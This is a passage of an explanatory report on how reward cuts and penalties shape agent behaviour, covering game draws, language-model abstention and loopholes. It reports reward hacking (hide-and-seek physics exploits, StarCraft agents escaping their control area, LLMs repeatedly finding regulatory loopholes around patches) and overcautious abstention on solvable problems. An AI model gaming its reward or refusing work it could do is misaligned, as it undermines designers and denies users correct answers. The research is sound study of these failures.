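A *zero-sum* reward, in which the two players' rewards always add up to 0, avoids the joint incentive. Whatever one player gains by drawing, the other loses, so a draw cannot leave both better off. (Rank-based rewards can keep the total fixed in a similar way when there are more than two players.)

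To reduce the reward for an unwanted win while keeping the game zero-sum, the designer has to reduce the loser's penalty by the same amount, as in the fourth row of the table. Even if a failed attempt leads to an ordinary loss, one of the players still has a reason to play on rather than draw. The player attempting the unwanted win stands to gain 0.5 or lose 1, so its threshold is 2/3. The opponent stands to gain 1 or lose 0.5, so it does better by playing on whenever the attempt would succeed less than 2/3 of the time. The disadvantage is that the victim of the shortcut loses less, and so has less reason to learn to defend against it.

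The last row gives a draw the same reward as a loss. Even a player with a 5 percent chance of winning should then refuse a draw, which prevents draw-seeking. But a player in a bad position gains nothing by getting a draw, so the agent has no reason to learn that skill. A designer could instead change the rules, for example by counting stalemate in chess as a win for the player who forces it. This would remove one kind of draw without changing the reward for the others, so players who wanted to draw could still repeat moves.

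### A wargame in which caution led to stalling

In a student project at Stanford, adding penalties to a game's own reward made agents play passively in self-play. The project, Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony*, simplified a wargame that the RAND Corporation designed to help defence planners think about limited resources and uncertain threats. An attacker and a defender choose their actions simultaneously for 20 turns, each with only partial information.

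Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, so that self-play would not begin with two random policies. It then played against saved versions of the other side. Wang and Soatto compared the game's native scoring with two modified rewards: a loss-averse version that penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and a version that penalised actions.

With the native reward, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the attacker rose from below 300 to nearly 1600 and the defender from about 1000 to nearly 2000. With the modified rewards, many games timed out, and both sides sometimes learned to protect their scores or avoid damaging engagements instead of trying to win.

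The threshold formula predicts this direction. Doubling the penalty for a loss from 1 to 2 raises the threshold to 2/3, exactly as halving the reward for a win does, because rewards of 1, 0 and −2 are twice 0.5, 0 and −1. Penalising each action also raises the threshold. If playing for a win takes ten more actions than waiting and the penalty is 0.02 per action, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Two equally strong players would then each average 0.2 less reward by playing for a win than by waiting.

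Wang and Soatto's explanation is that the game already rewards caution, so the extra terms rewarded it a second time. They also cite earlier work showing that even potential-based shaping can change which equilibrium agents reach when several learn together. The guarantee that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged is therefore less reassuring in self-play, where there may be several equilibria and some may be passive.

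The experiment is suggestive, but it does not establish how large a penalty causes stalling, because the report gives no figures for the sizes of the added terms or the time-out rates. The failed runs also did not pass the project's stability test, which required later generations to beat earlier ones reliably before the students compared strategies. Wang and Soatto therefore treat the training breakdown as their main finding about the modified rewards.

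The agents may have timed out because they learned that a quiet game brought more reward, or because they never learned to attack well. The second explanation is plausible because training was fragile in other ways. One configuration improved, collapsed and then partly recovered, and the students had to add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy to keep learning stable. The modified rewards also differed from a cut, since they penalised losses and actions rather than reducing the reward for a win.

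### Draw rates with zero-sum rewards

A much larger set of self-play runs used zero-sum outcomes, and most games stayed decisive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model write new two-player games and then trained other language models to play them. The games involve placing marks on a grid, betting on cards or trading resources. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. (A separate penalty for very long replies means that the training reward was not quite zero-sum, but it gives the players no obvious reason to draw.)

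The runs lasted 200 training steps. For comparison, the team also trained each model on three existing games: tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The table shows the percentage of games drawn in the first and last 20 steps. The two columns for generated games differ in how training estimated the average return, which it subtracted from each result.

| Model | Three existing games | Generated games, older estimate | Generated games, new estimate |
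|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 25.0 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 7.4 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 → 30.7 | 4.2 → 15.2 | 4.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.7 → 29.4 | 3.4 → 10.8 | 3.6 → 11.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9 → 30.7 | 3.0 → 12.5 | 2.7 → 11.1 |

Draw rates stayed between about 3 and 15 percent in the generated games but reached 25 to 31 percent in the three existing games, which are also zero-sum. Tic-tac-toe probably explains much of the difference, since it always ends in a draw when both sides play well. If the three games came up equally often, drawing every game of tic-tac-toe would alone produce a rate of 33 percent. A zero-sum reward removes the players' shared reason to draw, but good play can still end in a draw.

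Li and colleagues also screened out games likely to end in draws. They rejected a game if random play produced only draws, or if two simple bots that maximised their own scores reached a decisive result in fewer than 25 percent of matches. Random play produced a winner at least 90 percent of the time in the basic version of 26 of the 29 game families. The low draw rates therefore reflect the choice of games as well as the reward.

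Three variants with altered rules ended in a draw almost every time under random play, because random moves rarely completed the pattern that decides the game. One of them, in which a player loses by completing a three-by-three square, was used for self-play despite the screening.

In their instructions for the trading games, Li and colleagues warned the language model that two rational players would never trade if no exchange could help both, so every game would end in a draw. They also warned that swapping equal quantities of goods with very different values would usually hurt the player receiving the offer. The bots therefore had to complete at least one trade every two games on average. The rules could have made inaction the best choice even without a cut in the reward for winning.

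Draws also became more common during training in seven of the eight runs on generated games. In six of those, the rate more than tripled, growing about as fast proportionally as in the existing games. The final rates were lower than in the existing games partly because they started lower, and 200 steps is too few to show where the increase would stop. Li and colleagues did not train on the same games with rewards that favoured draws, so their results cannot show how many draws the zero-sum reward prevented.

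Frequent draws can also make it harder for training to correct the behaviour. If every action leads to a draw, training gets no useful signal, just as when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. Subtracting an average that differs from 0 still changes the policy after each game, but those changes cancel out on average, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Agents near a move limit

Many games end after a fixed number of moves. If the game then counts as a draw, a losing player has a reason to stall until the limit. Discounting strengthens this incentive, because at γ = 0.99 a reward of −1 for losing 200 steps from now counts as only −0.13. The winning player has a reason to finish before the limit, but without discounting or a penalty for delay it gains nothing by winning sooner than that.

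DeepMind's DeepNash had trouble finishing some games it could have won. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play on the board game Stratego. Each player hides the identity of 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Under the paper's rules, a game ended in a draw after 2,000 moves, or after 200 consecutive moves without an attack.

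DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one. This annoyed human opponents, and some games it could have won ended in draws. Perolat and colleagues limited how often it could repeat a threat and added an adjustment called *eagerness*, which made the draw seem closer than it was.

One of the inputs to DeepNash's network is a number r that rises from 0 just after an attack to 1 when the game becomes a draw. Eagerness replaced it with

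r′ = 1 − (1 − r)²

After 100 moves without an attack, r is 0.5 and r′ is 0.75, so the network receives the value it would normally receive after 150 moves. Both values reach 1 at the same time, so the actual deadline does not change. The adjustment can work only if the network prefers winning to drawing and has already learned to attack when a draw is near.

Perolat and colleagues applied the eagerness adjustment to DeepNash's play after training, so it changed neither the reward nor the policy's learned weights. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and drew at most 1.8 percent of its games against each of eight other programs. But the team used several adjustments in evaluation and did not report the draw rate without eagerness, so these results don't show how many draws it prevented.

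In chess games that counted as a loss if they reached 300 *plies* (single moves by either player), an agent learned to value draws more near the limit. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could improve between games without changing their weights. Each model played games, studied the results and revised a set of programs and notes for its next games. In chess, a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

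Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. After one game scored 0 at the limit, the model changed the engine to value draws more as the limit approached. In a later game, the engine held a draw until its opponent, the chess program Stockfish, made a mistake, and then won by checkmate.

The change fits the scoring because a draw is worth 0.5. Near the limit, the engine should keep playing for a win only if it has a better than even chance of finishing in time. Even with a large advantage, it should take the draw if it has too few moves left. Waiting could turn a draw into a loss in these chess games, unlike in Stratego, where it could turn a win into a draw.

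After its engine threw away winning games, the same model also revised how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. The changes therefore did not simply make the engine more willing to draw. The engine's score against opponents of the difficulty used in practice rose from 37.5 percent before any revisions to an average of 73.3 percent over the last five rounds, but the model made many other changes, so the new treatment of draws may have contributed little. As with DeepNash, no training reward changed. The model rewrote code to suit a fixed scoring rule, which demonstrates the incentive but not how reinforcement learning responds to it.

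### Faulty rewards that could be mistaken for draw-seeking

A missing terminal reward can also leave an agent with no reason to win. If the program stops a game before recording the result, then wins, draws and losses all earn 0, and an agent with no other reward gains nothing by attacking. Badly scaled rewards have a similar effect, because a bonus worth hundreds of points makes a win worth 1 almost irrelevant. In either case, the agent might look passive or draw-seeking when the problem is an error in the reward.

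*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows how badly such errors can damage learning, although it does not report whether the agents became passive. In the game, two players paint tiles on a ten-by-ten board and can lock tiles so the other player can't take them. The player with more tiles after 250 steps wins. An agent trained for 84,000 episodes won only 26.8 percent of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

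Singh found five faults. There was no reward for winning, and the bonus for locking tiles was far too large. The program gave 0.05 for every locked tile at every step, when it should have rewarded each new lock once. A tile locked with 200 steps left would therefore earn another 10 points, as much as gaining 100 tiles. The agent would keep collecting this bonus even if it did nothing else, so the fault could make standing still more attractive. (Singh reports returns of up to 10,000 points in either direction, which this bonus alone could not produce on a board of 100 tiles, so another error may have contributed.)

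The other three faults were in how the program assigned credit to early actions, scaled the agent's inputs and identified the winner. It identified the winner by comparing the players' total rewards instead of counting their tiles, so a developer looking for draw-seeking could not have trusted the record of wins and losses.

The missing terminal reward alone does not explain the failure. When Singh removed that reward from an otherwise corrected agent, the agent still won 87.1 percent of its games against random play, compared with 93.9 percent for the full version with the same seed. The step rewards for gaining and locking tiles were enough for it to learn to win. Removing the corrected method of assigning credit lowered the win rate to 9.6 percent, and removing the corrected input scaling lowered it to 12.6 percent. Singh ran each test with only one seed and did not test the oversized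 bonus separately, so how much the bonus contributed to the failure is unknown.

Correcting all five faults did not fully solve the problem. The agent's win rate against random play reached 73.5 percent after 8,000 episodes but fell to 21.6 percent after 12,000, while its win rate in self-play stayed near 50 percent. The two agents had adapted to each other and become worse against other opponents. Replacing the opponent with a random player in 20 percent of training episodes raised the average win rate to 77.1 percent across ten seeds.

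Games against a fixed weak opponent can therefore help distinguish draw-seeking from a failure to learn. A competent agent that prefers draws should still play for a win when its chance of winning is above its threshold, so after the cut to 0.5 it should try to beat a random player that it can defeat 90 percent of the time. An agent that loses most of those games has a different problem, which changing the reward for a draw is unlikely to fix.

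The developer can check the rewards by scripting two games, one that ends in a win and one that ends in a draw, and adding up each player's rewards in both. The totals show whether the result affects the rewards at all, whether other bonuses outweigh it, and whether the two players together earn more by drawing.

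## Do language models answer better or abstain when wrong guesses are paid less?

For a language model answering questions, "I don't know" is the safe result, like a draw in a game. Many developers train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 0, even when the guess is a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

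Guessing is therefore a rewarded shortcut. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to keep rewarding guesses. They also asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

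### How confident should a model be before it answers?

The designer can cut the reward for guessing by charging k for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0, the choice is the earlier one between attempting a task and doing nothing, with R = 1 and L = k. Answering is worthwhile when

p > k/(1 + k)

The break-even point is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.9 for k = 9. Kalai and colleagues run the calculation the other way. They choose a confidence t that the model should need and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

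If the reward for abstaining is a, the threshold becomes (a + k)/(1 + k), which has the same form as the threshold for refusing a draw. With k = 1, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining raises the threshold from 50 to 65 percent, and a penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 37.5 percent. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that a designer can get the same threshold by changing either a or k. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the abstention reward to control how often a model abstains partway through its reasoning.

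The formula also predicts that if k rises from 1 to 3, a model should stop answering questions on which its chance of success is between 50 and 75 percent. Most of those answers would have been correct, so any increase in k above 1 should remove more correct answers than errors. At k = 3, this is still wanted abstention if an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it is passivity if the penalty exaggerates the harm or if the model declines questions on which its chance of success is above 75 percent.

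Telling a model about the penalty has much less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics, and never on a set of medical questions. Some abstained more often on graduate-level science, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 to 21 percent.

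### What models gave up as the threshold rose

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents supplied for each question. They gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues kept that reward at 0 and varied k. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

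The last column below estimates the share of newly abandoned answers that would have been right. It is the fall in correct answers from the row above, divided by the fall in total answers. All figures except the rewards are percentages.

| Test and reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct share of answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, abstaining earns −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | |
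| CRAG, −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 17 |
| CRAG, 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 13 |
| CRAG, 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 63 |
| MATH, k = 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | |
| MATH, k = 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 14 |
| MATH, k = 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 90 |
| MATH, k = 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 83 |
| MATH, k = 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 88 |
| MedMCQA, k = 0 | 0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 | |
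| MedMCQA, k = 1 | 50 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 | 39 |
| MedMCQA, k = 2 | 67 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 | 49 |
| MedMCQA, k = 5 | 83 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 | 69 |

If the models followed the formula, the last column would always fall between the old and new thresholds. It does in seven of the ten steps and misses by about a point in another. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so small differences may be noise. For example, the 90 percent for MATH is based on a change of only two percentage points in abstention.

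Raising the threshold to 50 percent (k = 1) removed mostly errors in all three tests. Every further increase lost more correct answers than errors on CRAG and MATH, while on MedMCQA this began somewhere between k = 2 and k = 5. A designer who values avoiding an error about as much as gaining a correct answer therefore has little reason to go above k = 1.

The abstentions at moderate thresholds were also well targeted. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model that received 0 for abstaining abstained 84.5 percent of the time and answered the rest incorrectly. The model that lost 1 point for abstaining answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

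Mohamadi and colleagues checked this more directly by looking at how the model with no penalty had done on the MATH problems on which each penalised model mostly abstained. It had solved 34 percent of the problems that the k = 1 model declined, 41 percent for k = 2, 55 percent for k = 5 and 75 percent for k = 10. From k = 5 on, the same base model could solve most of the declined problems with different training.

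Even 75 percent is below the 91 percent needed at k = 10, so abstaining on that whole group was better than answering all of it. But a group with that average can include problems the model would nearly always solve. A third test used logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Mohamadi and colleagues list five of these puzzles as examples of extreme caution, and the k = 10 model abstained on 69 to 100 percent of its attempts at them. The model with no penalty solved two of these puzzles 86 and 88 percent of the time, which is below the threshold, but it solved the other three at least 98 percent of the time. If the k = 10 model could still solve those three, abstaining on them looks like passivity even by the standard of the training reward.

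### When abstention took over

At k = 10, the medical model abstained on 99.6 percent of MedMCQA questions. This was close to the best policy available to it, because answering raised the expected reward only when the chance of being right was above 91 percent, and none of the medical models got more than 87 percent of its attempted questions right. The penalty was too large for a model that answers about half the questions correctly, and further training at that penalty would not lead it to answer more.

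On the logic puzzles, the k = 10 model went through a temporary passive phase. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97 percent around step 80 and fell to about 10 percent by step 300, while it continued to abstain on more than 95 percent of hard ones. In the earlier softmax example, passivity also led for a while before the intended task overtook it. At k = 20, the model collapsed into abstaining on everything, according to the paper's main text. An appendix caption describes only a lower rate of answering, so it is unclear how complete the collapse was.

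In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward can make one model abstain on every question and another abstain on fewer than half. They trained two small models on MedMCQA with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
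|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Before training, Granite answered 47 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen 68 percent. For Granite, the average question therefore stops being worth attempting at a threshold between 37.5 and 50 percent, and its abstention rate jumped in that range.

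The threshold doesn't explain why Granite stopped answering altogether. When abstaining earned 0, Granite got about 71 percent of its attempts right. Answering those questions would have earned 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. However, Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions and Granite attempted about 21 of them, so the 71 percent is a rough estimate. Granite may have stopped answering because training compared eight answers to each question, and a group of eight abstentions gives the model no signal to start answering again.

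The opposite problem appeared on MATH. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, reinforcement learning raised Granite's accuracy from about 50 to 66 percent, but Granite never learned to abstain, because it almost never wrote "I don't know" before training and so had almost no abstentions to learn from.

Jha and colleagues then added a preliminary stage that taught the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The model then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, after which it abstained on 96 percent of the MATH problems and solved 2 percent. The threshold for answering was 50 percent, and the same base model had reached 66 percent accuracy without the preliminary stage, so most of this abstention was passivity. The preliminary stage also made the model worse at mathematics. Even with a penalty of 0.95 for abstaining, when the model rarely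 abstained, it solved only 25 percent of the problems.

On MedMCQA, the same preliminary method had the reverse effect. When the reward for abstaining was 0, the model abstained on 7 percent of the questions with the method and 78 percent without it. The reward for abstaining is therefore a poor guide to the abstention rate unless the designer also knows how the model behaved when reinforcement learning began.

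### Did the models know more or choose easier questions?

Accuracy on attempted questions increased with the penalty in all of Mohamadi and colleagues' tests. On MATH, it rose from 88.6 percent with no penalty to 93.3 percent at k = 1 and 95.8 percent at k = 10. A model could raise this accuracy by solving more problems or by skipping the ones it would have got wrong.

Their check on the declined problems separates the two explanations. The model with no penalty would have scored about 92.0 percent without the problems that the k = 1 model mostly declined, and about 95.5 percent without those that the k = 10 model declined. Choosing easier problems therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The remaining gap of about one point at k = 1 is no larger than the fall in answers with an unusable format, from 1.6 to 0.2 percent. On MedMCQA, the model with no penalty would have scored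 about 62 percent on the questions that the k = 1 model mostly answered, slightly better than the k = 1 model's 59 percent.

*TruthRL* leads to a similar conclusion. With retrieved documents, training with a reward of 0 for abstaining raised Llama's share of correct answers on CRAG from 49 to 57 percent, but training that penalised abstentions as heavily as errors raised it to 60 percent. Without documents, training with the reward of 0 lowered Llama's share slightly, from 40 to 39 percent. In the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B made far fewer errors with the reward of 0 than when abstentions were penalised (9 percent compared with 65), but it also gave fewer correct answers (25 percent compared with 35).

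So cutting the reward for guessing led these models to admit ignorance, which is half of what the designer wanted, but it did not lead them to know more. The penalised model in Countdown-Code could learn to solve the puzzles by practising, but practice can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model and its documents.

Abstaining more often can still prevent many errors while losing few correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about Kalai and colleagues' research, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24 percent and wrong on 75 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 percent, wrong on 26 percent and abstained on 52 percent, so its rate of correct answers was 2 points lower and its error rate 49 points lower. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a change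 in reward caused the difference.

A model sometimes abstains on a problem it can solve because one attempt at reasoning went badly. Mohamadi and colleagues let the k = 1 model try each logic puzzle up to 64 times and took its answer from the first attempt in which it didn't abstain. Correct answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent and abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent, so roughly four in five of the abstentions became correct answers.

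They also gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first, then to the next most cautious, until one answered. The full chain solved 90.0 percent of the problems and got 10.0 percent wrong, with an average of 1.58 attempts. The model with no penalty solved slightly fewer, 88.5 percent. A designer can therefore recover many of the correct answers lost under a high penalty, but most of the errors return too.

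### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

A designer can penalise overconfidence without rewarding abstention at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer. It earned

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident error earns close to −1, while an error with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². This always rises with p, so the model should give its best answer however unsure it is.

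Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score confidence, can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0 and incurs no penalty. An honest attempt with an even chance of success and a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.5 on average and loses about 0.69. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the honest attempt's chance of success is below about 65 percent.

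Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was nearly the same with the penalty (62.1 percent) as with the usual reward of 1 or 0 (63.0 percent), but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. They didn't vary the weight of the penalty, so the result doesn't show how large the penalty could be before accuracy dropped noticeably.

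A user can turn these confidences into abstentions by ignoring answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their own version on MATH to compare the two methods. At k = 1 the results were close. At k = 10 both methods had error rates just under 3 percent, but the model trained directly with that penalty solved 62.9 percent of the problems, against 42.7 percent for the model with a confidence threshold. The stated confidences were least useful at the strictest threshold, because many correct answers had confidences just below it.

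### Penalties on long answers and tool calls

The same arithmetic applies to a penalty on length or tool use. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a web search raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 80 percent. The search raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.6, so the model gains from searching if the penalty is less than 0.4. A penalty of 0.05 would discourage only searches that raise the chance of a correct answer by less than 2.5 percentage points, which makes the model more efficient. A penalty of 0.5 would make it answer without searching.

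If the model has only a 30 percent chance of being right without a search, it should abstain when it can't search. A search that raises the chance to 80 percent then adds 0.6 to the expected reward, so abstaining is the best choice if the penalty for searching is higher than that. A model that abstains because of a penalty on tools can therefore seem to be cautious about facts.

Reasoning has a similar break-even point. With a penalty of 0.0001 per *token* (a word or part of a word), 2,000 more tokens reduce the reward by 0.2, so they have to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points to break even. Training that divides by the spread of rewards within a group can magnify even a tiny penalty, as it did with Wang's bonus for predictable observations. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest reward, and training pushes the model towards giving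 up sooner.

Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles offers some evidence, because it penalised answers longer than 4,096 tokens half as much as errors. At the start of training, the model hit that limit on about 90 percent of hard puzzles and 25 percent of easy ones. Its answers became shorter during training, and overruns nearly disappeared. With error penalties of 1 to 5, it still attempted at least 85 percent of the easy puzzles, which suggests that its reasoning became more efficient. It abstained on 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones, so much of the reduction in length there came from abstaining.

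The model's written reasoning fits this explanation. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions and found that the reasoning mentioned time or effort in 59 percent of them, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." In one case the k = 10 model followed the same steps as a successful solution and quit just before the end. But the penalty for overrunning rose in proportion to the penalty for errors, so the experiment can't show which of them made the model stop. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary one penalty while holding the other fixed, and measure both average answer length and accuracy on problems that need long reasoning.

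## When does another loophole replace the old one?

The earlier calculations assumed a single shortcut, but many tasks contain several. After a cut, training favours whichever remaining behaviour earns the most, if the agent finds it. In the earlier example, the shortcut earned 0.4 and an attempt at the intended task earned 0.25 on average. Suppose the task also contains a second loophole that earns 0.3. Cutting the first shortcut's reward below 0.25 would no longer lead to the intended behaviour, because the second loophole would earn more. The designer would have to bring both loopholes below 0.25 or raise the average reward for attempting the intended task above 0.3.

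The agent may have tried the second loophole only rarely, say once in 10,000 episodes, while attempting the intended task once in 100. In the softmax example with the first shortcut's reward cut to −0.2, the preference for the intended task would at first rise about 90 times as fast as the preference for the second loophole, although the loophole earns more. The designer would see the agent shift to the intended task and might stop training there. Longer training, more exploration or a more capable model could still uncover the loophole, but a policy that settles on the intended behaviour may explore so little that it never finds it.

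### Cutting one behaviour or repairing the flaw

A designer can lower the reward for one specific behaviour or fix the flaw that makes it rewarding. Walling off the boat's lagoon, for example, would leave the flaw in place, because targets would still reappear everywhere else on the course.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a research environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including the rechargeable shields that some units carry. The agents let an enemy's shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the enemy.

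Suppose that each point of damage earns 1 and that an enemy's shield has 80 points. Each time the shield recovers, the agents can earn another 80 by draining it again. If the designer penalised them for backing away while it recovers, the agents could stay close and hold their fire, or alternate between two enemies. Subtracting 1 for every point that an enemy regains would repair the flaw, because a full cycle of draining and recovery would earn 80 and lose 80, whatever manoeuvre the agents used. This is a case of potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the enemies' remaining health and shields fall.

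This broader kind of repair worked for an agent that played the adventure game Pokémon Red. Its developer, Peter Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the difference required for a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

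A penalty for standing near the flowers would have left the water as a source of reward, whereas the higher threshold stopped the repeated rewards from all the animations at once. This is a clear example of an agent moving to a new loophole after the reward for the old one was cut, but it comes from a developer's account of one project and gives no figures.

### Games in which agents found something else

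In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, a repair led first to intended behaviour and later to new loopholes. Two teams of agents trained against each other in a simulated space with movable walls, boxes and ramps. In early versions the space had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

Before the repair, the hiders could always win by running away, so they gained nothing from trying other strategies. Afterwards, they learned to barricade themselves in rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, which were the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for. With further training, the agents also exploited errors in the simulated physics. Seekers rode on boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and hiders forced ramps out through the walls of the play area.

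Dharna and colleagues trace this case to an OpenAI blog post and to Jeff Clune, one of their co-authors. The case doesn't isolate the effect of cutting the reward, because the researchers also changed the environment.

The StarCraft agents may offer a second example, but the order of events is uncertain. Some agents learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently, so their reward rose. Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the designers fixed the problem with the shields, but Jakob Foerster, the researcher they quote, places it in the first experiments without reward shaping. The reward for damage was a shaping reward, so the agents may have left the area before anyone fixed the shields, or in separate runs. The designers stopped the behaviour by changing how the boundary worked, not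 by changing the reward.

Their 26 cases do not include the story of a game agent that ended its episodes early to escape a time penalty. Kobayashi's pendulum controllers, which learned to fall over under a negative step reward, are better evidence of that kind of behaviour.

### A hundred rounds of patches

These anecdotes involve one or two repairs each. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeated the process up to 100 times. They built 72 simulated settings in which a language model has to do well under a set of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with loopholes that later amendments had closed, and removed the amendments. The model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan, without being asked to find a loophole. A second language model works out which actions the plan involves and what score they would earn.

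When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch that forbids the loophole and adds it to the rules. A plan that breaks a patch earns 0, so each patch removes all reward for one loophole. A plan that complies earns between 0.5 and 2, depending on how its score ranks in its group and whether it beats the best score so far. Because the bonus for a new record also encourages the model to go beyond what worked before, this reward may favour new loopholes more than an ordinary reward would.

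Liu and colleagues first trained a 30-billion-parameter model for ten rounds in each setting, with six plans per round. In the settings based on real regulations, its plans covered 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. The same model covered 43 percent when it received the growing list of patches but no training. Training therefore helped it find new loopholes after each patch. But with neither training nor patches, the model covered 54 percent when it wrote 60 plans in a single pass.

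The team then extended training to 100 rounds in five of these settings.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

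The model kept finding new loopholes through all 100 rounds, but the best scores came earlier, by round 12 in three settings. This fits the choice model. The patches removed the loopholes that gave the most reward, and the model moved to others that gave less.

Liu and colleagues attribute the accumulation to what the patches changed, since many restricted the visible part of the rules that produced the points but left the underlying mechanism intact. In the drug patent and credit card settings, later plans kept the structure of earlier exploits and adapted to the wording of the patches. Suppose an agency earns points for every case it closes and splits cases to raise the number. A patch that forbids splitting a case into more than three parts still allows the agency to split every case into three. Scoring the agency on the number of people it helps would remove the gain from splitting. More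 generally, training against an imperfect detector can leave a shortcut in place in a form the detector is more likely to miss.

If later plans often reuse a mechanism, the 64 loopholes in the drug-patent setting probably come from fewer than 64 separate flaws. A smaller number of better-targeted patches might have closed many of the loopholes. A language model wrote all the patches, and an expert who understood the mechanism might have written better ones.

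By the last round, the patches may have blocked honest plans as well as loopholes. None of the final plans passed in four of the five settings, and 17 percent passed in the airline ticket setting. The study counts loopholes but not honest plans, so we can't tell from it whether the model would have switched to the intended behaviour if the patches had left it an easier way to comply.

In all 32 settings based on real regulations, Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by six values between 0 and 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even when they were 20 times their original size, the model found most of the loopholes that real amendments had closed.

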